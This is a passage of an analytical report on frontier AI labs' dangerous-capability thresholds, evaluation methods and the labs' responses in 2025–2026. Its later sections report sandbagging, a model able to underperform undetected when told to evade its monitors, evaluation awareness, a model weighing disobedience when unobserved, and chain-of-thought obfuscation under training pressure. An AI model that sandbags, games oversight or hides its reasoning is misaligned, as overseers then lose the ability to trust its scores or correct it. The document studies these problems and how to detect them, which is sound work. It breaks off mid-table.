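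In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to provide much of the answer to persuasive AI but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Google DeepMind took a middle course, with a critical capability level for harmful manipulation that it calls exploratory. A model reaches that level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that would reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company recommends only moderate security for such a model because the harm would come slowly and people could defend themselves.

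Two studies from 2026 would support opposite decisions if judged only by their headlines. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reported an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point.

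The studies are consistent with each other. Velez and colleagues also tested a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, and it moved opinion by 21 points. AI is therefore very good at persuading people who are arguing with it, but much worse at changing their minds without their noticing. Many people fear covert persuasion most because users cannot refuse an argument they don't notice.

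Whether these results cross a threshold depends almost entirely on its wording. A threshold set at the ability of the best human persuaders would have been crossed in June. One based on Karnofsky's measure of effect per dollar probably would have been too. If an AI conversation has three times the effect of a canvasser's visit and costs a hundredth as much, each dollar buys 300 times the persuasion. The results remain far from OpenAI's old Critical level, because moving average opinion by 21 points on one policy is very different from persuading almost anyone to act against their own interests. Neither study measured expected harm. Less than one percentage point can decide a close election, but changing someone's view on an economic policy does not necessarily change their vote, and rival campaigns could use the same tools against each other.

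On this evidence, OpenAI was right that persuasion does not belong with abilities that could cause sudden and irreparable disaster, but that did not by itself justify dropping it from the framework altogether. The company's research categories cover abilities that could cause severe harm but do not meet the criteria for tracking, and persuasion seems to fit that description at least as well as some of the abilities now on the list. Because of the law, persuasion has since returned in another form, as a tier for harmful manipulation in OpenAI's governance framework.

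### Common thresholds or separate ones

These differing thresholds make it difficult for outsiders to use the companies' announcements as evidence. The Dukakis Institute argues that OpenAI applied "Critical", a threshold on its own scale, to its own model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it corresponds to another developer's threshold. The institute proposes a registry of AI systems that have crossed significant thresholds, which would also record the evaluations behind each classification, the tools the systems can use and the safeguards they require. The institute is promoting a registry of its own design, but its complaint is fair, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cyber thresholds differently.

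Governments could go further and agree on the thresholds themselves. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. People with very different politics could support this red line, partly because it leaves so much open to interpretation. For example, it does not specify whether a manager who approves a month of automated research in advance has approved each resulting improvement.

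The companies themselves give the best practical reason for common rules. Google DeepMind warns that some of its safeguards will do society little good unless other developers adopt them. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that they do not compete by lowering them. Both companies would gain if their rivals had to bear the same costs, which is a reason to check the details of their proposals, but they could still be right about the problem.

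There is also a serious case for leaving thresholds to each company. The people who build the models are the first to learn that a threshold no longer fits, and they can rewrite it in weeks. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and a treaty or statute that copied the March wording would have preserved that version's mistakes. Some thresholds also depend on what happens inside a company. Google DeepMind plans to use evidence about its own pace of research when it assesses automated AI research, because it thinks outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into that ability than it does.

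The weakness of this case is that the company also assesses its own work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they largely depend on self-reporting. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep. It also fears that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

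Companies' results can be comparable even if their thresholds differ. Regulators could set a common definition of severe harm and a common baseline for uplift, and require every developer to report results on a few shared tests as well as its own tests. Developers could still add and revise thresholds, provided they published their reasons. A model might still reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching Google DeepMind's, but people outside both companies could see whether the difference came from the model, the test or the assumptions about harm.

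## How tests show that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold describes a capability. To test whether a model has it, testers have to decide who might cause the harm and how, choose a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, get the model to perform it as well as it can, score the result, and judge whether the score shows that the model has the capability. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

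### From a sentence to a number

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. To test for this, testers first have to work out what stops such people now. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages and identifies the main obstacle at each. At some stages the obstacle is missing information, which a chatbot can supply, and at others it is materials, equipment or hands-on skill. If testers misjudge the obstacle, they will measure help that an attacker doesn't need.

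They then need a proxy, a task that is safe and legal but requires the same ability. Proxies tend to cover whatever is easiest to test. Anterola and colleagues find that most biological tests focus on the information a model can provide, and that testers have no agreed way to measure AI's help with two of the later stages, where the consequences could be greatest.

A cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows the effect of elicitation most clearly. In it, models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails to finish the attack on one budget may finish it on a larger one, so a score means little unless the testers state the budget.

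How two models compare can also depend on which score is used. Two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both averaged about 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, however, two equally able models would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time.

Even a good test score doesn't settle what the threshold means. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether its model Claude Opus 4.7 passed the lower of the company's two biological thresholds. It added that many models already gave "significant help" if the higher threshold was read literally, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. A better test would not have resolved this, because the doubt was about how the threshold was worded.

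If each of the five steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, all five would be right only 59% of the time.

### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

Many early safety tests were rule-out tests. These are so much easier than the dangerous task that a model which fails them, after proper elicitation, cannot have the dangerous ability. Passing is only weak evidence that a model has it. Rule-out tests are quick and inexpensive to run, and they are a sound basis for releasing models that keep failing them.

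Models no longer fail many of the tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has acknowledged that its long written questions about biological threats are saturated: models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-level questions about practical laboratory problems, human experts score about 22%. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o, from 2024, at about 30% and GPT-5.5 at about 52%. The test can still rank models, but it can no longer show that a leading model is less capable than an expert.

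At that point the developer can no longer rule the ability out, but it hasn't proved that the model is dangerous. To show that a model has the ability, it needs a test that harmless models would fail. The most convincing is a limit evaluation, which testers make as realistic as they can. Anterola and colleagues consider Anthropic's expert uplift trials the closest to this in biology, because they cover most of the process. Anthropic had decided in advance that a twofold improvement would count as a signal. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 that November. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors.

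These figures come from small samples and have no published confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether the true value behind the 1.97 is below 2, or whether Opus 4.6 was really worse than its predecessor. The company was right to set a threshold in advance, but the trial was too imprecise to show which side of it a model was on.

A larger trial would be more precise but much more expensive. A trial in a real laboratory needs recruits, supervised space and weeks of work, and developers have released better models by the time the results are out. Trials also cannot safely be fully realistic, because the most faithful test of whether novices could learn a dangerous skill would teach it to them. Even a limit evaluation therefore has to use harmless substitutes and leave part of the question to judgment.

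### Novices in the laboratory

In an early controlled study in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans.

Plans on paper leave out the laboratory work, which researchers later tested using models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed a sequence of three linked tasks. Access to LLMs did not improve the completion rate.

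But very few people in either group completed the sequence, so the trial could have missed a real effect. In a trial with 75 people in each group, if four people without a model succeeded, at least 13 with one would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. Such a trial would probably miss a doubling of novices' chance of success, from about 5% to about 11%. The result is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show that they gave no help.

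Another approach uses only tasks that can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much LLMs helped novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, who could program, took on longer coding tasks, typically one each. This design costs less than laboratory work and can cover far more questions, including those in the Virology Capabilities Test. But one unusually able participant can noticeably shift the average in a group of ten, and the study didn't test hands-on skills such as keeping a cell culture alive.

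Expert-level questions and laboratory trials can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model. The questions measure what a model knows when an expert has phrased the problem in the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask, notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete, or have the manual skill to carry it out. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

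The trial also tested the participants' skill with LLMs. Its report suggests that future studies could give participants more training with the models, which would be a form of elicitation. A determined attacker with six months might learn to use a model much better than a volunteer does.

For thresholds that concern novices, the laboratory trial is better evidence than the question sets, although it tested models that are now well over a year old. The question sets may be more accurate for thresholds that concern trained biologists, who know what to ask, but there are fewer trials to check them against. Anterola and colleagues complain that many evaluations still concentrate on novices.

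The gap between knowing and doing may also narrow without novices getting any better, because a user's lack of skill matters less if a model can direct laboratory equipment itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November 2026 model, had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A simulation can't reproduce everything that goes wrong at a real bench, but it can show whether models are getting closer to doing this work long before anyone repeats the full trial.

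### Attempts, success and harm

A test result, even a good one, does not say how much damage to expect. Anterola and colleagues propose to work this out separately for each way of causing harm, which they call a pathway:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. One pathway in their cybercrime model is stealing account credentials through deceptive messages, with 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success. The second row below is an invented example in which AI raises the number of attempts by 5% and the success rate to 11%.

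| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| With AI | 84 million | 11% | $10,000 | $92.4 billion |

These modest changes add $12.4 billion in harm a year. The method also multiplies the added harm by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model. If restricting the model to vetted customers cut criminals' use to 5% of what it would be with public access, the added harm would be $620 million a year.

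Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview and estimate that public access would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below the $1 billion in California's law, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective use to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

The estimate rests on uncertain inputs. It starts from a figure of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose their own illustrative values for the division into pathways, the effect of AI and the effect of restricted access. The model also leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. Skeptics who expect countermeasures to keep up will object most to this omission, and Anterola and colleagues partly answer them by trying other values. Even if AI helped defenders enough to cancel all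 the added harm from low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain. But they do not test the case in which AI also helps defenders against skilled intruders.

About 73% of the estimated harm comes from low-skill crime, spread across very many small thefts. California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so a model's expected harm could far exceed that amount without making any one catastrophe likely. Expected harm is a reasonable guide to how much society should spend on defence, but the risk of a sudden disaster needs a separate estimate.

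The method makes it easier to find out what people disagree about. Two people who reach different answers can compare their figures for attempts, success, harm and access, and the figure that differs most may be the main source of their disagreement.

A model reaches the lowest level of the proposed cyber threshold by completing the 32-step attack, on a fixed budget and with fixed tools, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they use is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. It is about 0.25% after one success in ten attempts and 2.5% after two. Requiring it to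 be at least 1% would prevent one success in ten attempts from counting, as they intended.

### Why biology has no number yet

In cybersecurity, researchers can check estimates of all three quantities against crime surveys, breach reports and simulated attacks. Experts can also estimate them in biology, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no record exists to check the estimates against. The number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

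An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is also the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting through the planning stage from 50% to 95%, and the chance of getting through everything after it is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance nearly doubles, from 0.5 in 10,000 to 0.95 in 10,000, but remains tiny. More help with planning can't raise it much further, because success at that stage is already close to certain. If AI instead made an attacker ten times as likely to get through the hardest later stage, the overall chance would rise tenfold.

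This is why a model with very high scores on knowledge tests may add little to the danger, and why tests of the later stages would be very valuable. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this. Some stages can be completed by several routes, and an attacker needs only one to work. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of success. Laboratory automation and specialised design tools may also be weakening the physical obstacles.

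They looked for a biological test that covered the whole process, that other organisations had validated, and that models had not saturated, but found none. They think expert estimates are still needed of how much AI helps at each of the hard stages, made by a standard method that all companies accept. They therefore describe only what a threshold would look like once those estimates existed. One such threshold would be crossed if the attacker's chance of success doubled in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, with most of the improvement at the stages that now hold attackers back.

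Without a number, a company that reports whether a biological threshold has been crossed is reporting an expert judgment. The lack of a number does not show that the danger is small or justify the most frightening figure someone can produce.

### A break in the trend of AI progress

Anterola and colleagues look for the effect of automated AI research on the speed of AI progress. They do not try to estimate its harm, because nothing like it has happened before. A company would cross their threshold if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

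Three months of progress at five times the usual rate gives 15 months' worth, which is 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a year at double the usual rate, gives 24 months' worth, which is also 12 more than usual. The proposal therefore reconciles Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, provided that OpenAI's "several months" means three and both companies measure from the same baseline.

To measure progress they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmarks into one scale. If C is a company's score and t is the release date, the rate of improvement from one leading model to a later one is

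r = (C later − C earlier) / (t later − t earlier)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate and the two releases are at least three months apart.

For example, on Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That 16-point rise is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year calculated from two earlier Claude models. Crossing the threshold would have required a rise of about 30 points in those 134 days, so Anthropic did not cross it.

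A two-point error in either score would change the ratio by about a third, and drawing the baseline from only two models adds uncertainty. Companies can also influence the result by choosing when to release a model, and a speed-up could have other causes, such as a large purchase of computer chips. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking what went into the research as well as what came out. But they argue that a fivefold speed-up would justify more caution whatever its cause, because society would have less time to adapt to each new ability.

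A company could instead ask its researchers how much faster they work with AI. A survey is quick and can detect a change before there is a new model to test. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by 19%. Even accurate answers would not show how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments to run.

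Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) draws a similar distinction. The company found that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, with people still involved, but that the whole process had not sped up significantly. A survey of only the automated parts could have made the change look much larger.

Task-length measures, which record how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, test ability more directly than a survey. By May 2026, however, METR's set contained only a few tasks that the best models could not do, which left little room to measure further progress. Anterola and colleagues chose the index partly for that reason. Completing long tasks would also show only that a model could do research work, whereas the trend test is meant to detect whether such work has made a difference.

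The trend test is the most likely to persuade a skeptic, because it relies on a change in results that outsiders can see. It is also the slowest, because it detects progress made before the latest model was available to help with research. By the time the test gives an alarm, a more capable model is already helping. A company that wants earlier notice has to use less conclusive evidence. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, for example, depends on how useful a model is as a research assistant. None of the company's GPT-5.6 models reached it in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), but GPT-6.2 Astra did in November.

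### When a capable model gets a low score

Misleadingly low scores usually result from weak elicitation. Testers may give a model too small a budget or poor tools, or leave its trained refusals in place. To avoid this, they can set and publish a generous budget, use a version of the model without refusals, and let an outside team try to raise the score. These steps can't prove that a model has done its best, because someone may find a better method after release, but each failed attempt to raise the score makes it less likely that the model has a large hidden ability.

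Sandbagging is harder to counter, because more effort by the testers may not help. One defence is to read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the September model, shows that this defence has weakened. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected. It was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there.

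OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so this was a finding about capability, not about what the model tends to do unprompted. It still makes low scores less reassuring. Testers could once cite a model's reasoning as evidence that it had made an honest attempt, but reasoning is much weaker evidence if a model can fake it.

A model can sandbag only if it can tell when it is being tested. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". This can be harmless, as when a student wonders what an examiner wants. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

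In an example OpenAI published, a model had instructions not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoning that perhaps nobody would know, then decided that the testers could see it and obeyed. A grader who saw only the answer would have recorded good behaviour, but the model's reasoning suggests that it might have disobeyed if it had thought no one was looking.

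It is uncertain how often models recognise that they are being tested. Forkast, a news site, reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at length. This figure is likely to be too low because such counts miss any awareness the model doesn't write down.

Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. Its scores fell slightly on the biological tests for the High level but improved a little overall on those for the Critical level. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, though more as a general problem than because of these scores.

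The slight fall is weak evidence of sandbagging. Random variation or a change in training could just as easily have caused it, and OpenAI treated the model as having reached the High level regardless. A similar dip would be more serious if the threshold had not yet been crossed, because it could one day keep a model below that threshold, and testers would have no reliable way to tell why the score had fallen. Laboratory trials are not entirely free of this problem. Anterola and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 4.6 may have seemed less helpful than its predecessor because it recognised the trial.

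### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed the unmentioned shortcuts, and the drop in openly discussed ones would have made the penalty look successful.

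Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The rule seems right, but companies have found it hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a related mistake in around 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

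Keeping the rule may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, found that when researchers penalised a model for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its final answer, the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The experiments were small and used toy tasks, so the effect may be weaker in the training of a large model. If it isn't, ordinary training for well-behaved answers would gradually make the reasoning less informative.

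Evaluators can watch what a model does instead of what it writes. According to Forkast, monitors that saw only actions did better with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor. Watching actions helps with theft or sabotage, which leave traces. It helps much less with sandbagging, where the only action is a wrong answer that looks the same as an honest mistake. To detect sandbagging, testers can train the model a little more on correct answers. If its score then rises far more than that training could explain, it probably had the ability already. This works best where testers have correct answers to train on, so it is least useful for abilities beyond those of human experts.

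### When a high score means less than it seems

A model can also score well because its training data contained the answers. Testers check for this contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the scores. In 2024, researchers wrote about 1,200 new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had therefore inflated some models' scores, but it did not explain the leading models' success.

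New test questions soon end up in training data because people discuss them online. OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, avoids this by using 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model has to predict whether each experiment supported a hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the results, but with only 21 of them, a model that was right half the time on average could easily score anywhere from 6 to 15. The test can therefore separate a very good model from a poor one but can't track gradual improvement.

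Even without contamination, a high score may not mean that a model can do real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

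GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anterola and colleagues would use to detect automated research. A company could raise its index score quickly and gain much less in research ability, which would cause a false alarm. A real gain could also go undetected if a model became much better at choosing research questions, which few benchmarks measure.

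Users have noticed a similar gap. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra and describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Mowshowitz thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Developers who use AI to grade safety tests should therefore have people grade a sample, or the scores may rise because the models have learned what the grader rates highly.

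Epoch AI's results are reasonable evidence against claims that AI is about to replace researchers, but they are weaker evidence against claims about misuse. An employee has to be reliable, while an attacker who can try many times may need only one success. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten would therefore be dangerous despite being unreliable, at least where failed attempts use few resources and do not alert anyone.

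### Deciding close cases

When tests don't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to choose which mistake it would rather risk. In 2025, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High level for biology but treated the model as if it did, which left the buffer that Karnofsky recommended. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 and its lower biological threshold.

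A "High" classification may mean that a company has seen the ability or only that it could not rule the ability out. A precautionary classification is therefore not proof of danger. The absence of any attack does not prove that the classification was wrong either, because the company never said that the model had the ability, and its safeguards may have worked.

Companies could avoid much of this confusion by publishing in advance, for each threshold, which results would lead them to say the ability is present and which would lead them to say it is absent. They would treat anything in between as undecided and apply the safeguards without claiming to have found the danger. In Anthropic's uplift trials, for example, the ability would count as present if the whole confidence interval lay above 2, and absent if it all lay below 2. A result of 1.97 from a small trial would then be undecided, and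 people on both sides could see that the next step was a larger trial.

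## What companies did when their thresholds were reached

A promise about thresholds means most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI first treated a model as having reached a serious threshold in 2025, when keeping the promise was fairly easy, but it was harder in 2026.

### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which its policy required for any model that reached its lower biological threshold. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not found that the model reached the threshold either. The policy at the time required Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could make a convincing case that the model was below it, and Anthropic kept that commitment.

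One part of ASL-3 was a set of classifiers, smaller models that monitored conversations in real time and blocked help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The other was more than 100 security measures to make the weights harder to steal. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. The new wording may have been more realistic, since a trusted insider is very hard to stop. But because the change came before the release, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model to meet the old standard.

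In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model the company treated as High in biology, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's framework left more room for judgement than Anthropic's policy did. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, could decide that a model had or had not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI had committed to start work on safeguards once a model looked likely to cross a threshold, but not to treat uncertain cases as crossings, so it did somewhat more than its framework required.

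Both companies had their safeguards running on the day of release, so neither had to do the harder part of an if-then commitment, which is to wait when the safeguards are not ready.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, it still classed the model as High in biology only as a precaution. OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra scored above the company's preset mark on three, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three are saturated. On one of those two, Astra scored 63% against a mark of 80% and passed only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Without the two doubtful tests, the result is one pass and one fail. OpenAI says that laboratory studies may yet change the classification, but it has set no deadline for settling it. A company can keep safeguards in place for years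 this way without establishing whether its model has reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if its models came to need protections it had not yet built, it would stop training more powerful ones until it had built them. It withdrew this promise in February 2026. As far as outsiders know, the promise had never required it to stop training.

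One reason it gave was that the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. As with Opus 4, tests could leave the company unable to either rule out a danger or demonstrate it. This uncertainty is a better argument against pausing than against safeguards. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so even a modest probability of danger justifies it. A company that pauses could lose its place in the market, and ambiguous tests may not show a high enough probability of danger to justify that.

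The other reason was that rivals had made no binding promise to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new policy's warning that a pause by one developer, while others carried on without strong safeguards, "could result in a world that is less safe". Rivals had not been bound in 2023 either, but by 2026 Anthropic had less hope that competitors and governments would soon follow its example, and the models that might have triggered a pause were much closer.

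Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the change and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. He credited the old policy with pushing the company to build the protections it switched on in 2025. But he thought that requirements too demanding for one company to meet alone could do more harm than good, because they give its staff a reason to interpret the evidence too favorably. He had already proposed an escape clause in 2024, so his position had changed less than it may seem.

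A promise with an escape clause is still stronger than no promise. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic could have addressed its worry about competitors with a similar clause and kept its promise to pause in all other cases.

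In the February policy, Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic makes both judgements itself, and when several developers are nearly level, each can honestly believe that another is ahead.

Chris Painter, policy director at the testing organisation METR, told Time magazine that the change showed how far methods for assessing and reducing risk had fallen behind the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. GovAI was more sympathetic to the change because it prefers honesty to promises that a company will not keep. Painter's worry seems more serious for anyone hoping to use thresholds to settle disputes, because if crossing a threshold leads to a report that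 weighs many considerations, people can argue about the report for as long as they argued about the danger.

The withdrawal is weak evidence that Anthropic never believed its own warnings, since a company that feared its rivals' models would also have wanted to keep up with them. Anthropic also continued to hold models back. Axios reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and that its head of product management called the release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so no written rule about cyber ability required the safer version.

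### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's promise to stop was still in force when it was triggered in August 2026. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the classification on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

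Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is its most quotable result but the least informative. The benchmark is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 had scored 78.5%, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. But the flaws were public, and OpenAI thinks Astra's score may be inflated because the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. A model with moderate skill and an excellent memory might have scored nearly as high.

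OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have memorized those flaws, so finding them is better evidence than the perfect score.

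The closest thing to a limit evaluation was a set of trials on widely used, well-defended software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then watched without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

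Irregular, an outside security lab, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

One could fairly argue from Irregular's result that Astra fell short of Critical, since OpenAI's definition requires success against many hardened systems. But the findings may not conflict. OpenAI let Astra search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet, so OpenAI's tests may have brought out more of the model's ability. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened". However, OpenAI mentions several expert trials and describes two successes without saying how many other targets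 the experts tried. That number matters because two successes in two attempts would be much stronger evidence than two in twenty.

OpenAI also set no score in advance for its cyber tests, or at least published none. Its safety report on Astra does give a preset score for each biology test, above which the result would have suggested that Astra had crossed the threshold. For cyber, the company judged the evidence as a whole. It was right not to wait for more, because the evidence showed that Astra was far better than earlier OpenAI models at finding and exploiting flaws and could beat some strong defences on its own.

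### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's response was more complicated than the halt its framework requires. Under the framework, once a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

| 2026 | What OpenAI had concluded | What it held back | What it went on with |
|---|---|---|---|
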